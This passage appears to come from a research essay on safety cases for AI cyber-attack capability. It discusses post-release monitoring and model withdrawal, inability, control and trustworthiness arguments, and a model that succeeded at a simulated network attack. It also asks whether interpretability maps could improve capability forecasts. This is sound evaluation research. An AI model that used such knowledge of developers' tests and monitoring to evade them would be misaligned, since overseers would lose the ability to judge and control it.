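Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch attacks unlike any that experts know. The developer watches for new kinds of attack, revises the safety case when one appears, and has a procedure for withdrawing the model quickly. They acknowledge that harm may happen faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal is no longer effective because other people have copies.

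Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move to arguing that safeguards prevent the harm (control arguments), and then that the model would not cause it even if it could (trustworthiness arguments). Mythos Preview has already succeeded at the simulated attack three times, so a developer cannot argue that it is unable to do so. A developer could still argue that real networks are harder to attack, but would need separate evidence.

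An end-to-end test partly avoids the need to list routes, because the model can use any route the test environment allows. It cannot show what the model would do in a different environment, so testers would need several environments that differ in ways that matter. Component tests remain useful because they can give warning earlier, while success at the whole task is too rare to measure.

### What an internal map could add

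A map of a network's internals might reveal a way to do a dangerous task that experts had not listed. Researchers could trace how a model completes similar but harmless tasks and look for steps missing from the list. For example, if a model repaired programs without first locating the fault in a separate step, a test of locating faults would be a bad proxy for program repair. The researchers could then choose a better proxy before arguing that the model can't do the dangerous task.

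A map could also show that several steps of a task depend on the same component. If the failures at those steps all come from that component, the steps succeed or fail together, and a forecast that treats them as independent will underestimate the chance of completing the task. The shared component would be a natural target for monitoring, or for removal if few harmless tasks need it.

Current methods would often give misleading answers to both questions. An attribution graph covers one prompt, while an attack may require thousands of tokens. Circuits made of large parts overlap even for unrelated tasks, so finding the same MLP block behind two steps is weak evidence that they will fail together. Disturbing that block would give better evidence if it made both steps fail but left unrelated tasks working. Even then, a map of the network would leave out shared causes of failure outside it,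 such as the target's defences.

None of the cyber forecasts described above uses an internal map. Rodriguez and colleagues used incident data, expert judgement and security challenges, and the two studies led by Murray used benchmark scores and estimates from real or simulated experts. Touzet and colleagues say that interpretability can currently give limited help in reducing uncertainty about models. Clymer and colleagues list interpretability as possible evidence for control and trustworthiness, but their inability arguments depend on tests of behaviour.

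Researchers could use harmless tasks with many steps, such as repairing programs, to test whether a map improves forecasts. They would first measure the component skills separately. They would then make one forecast from those measurements alone and another that also uses what the map shows about shared parts and missing steps. They would record both forecasts before testing the model on the whole tasks, and then compare the errors. They should choose tasks that the model completes only some of the time, because both forecasts would look accurate on tasks that it always or never completes.
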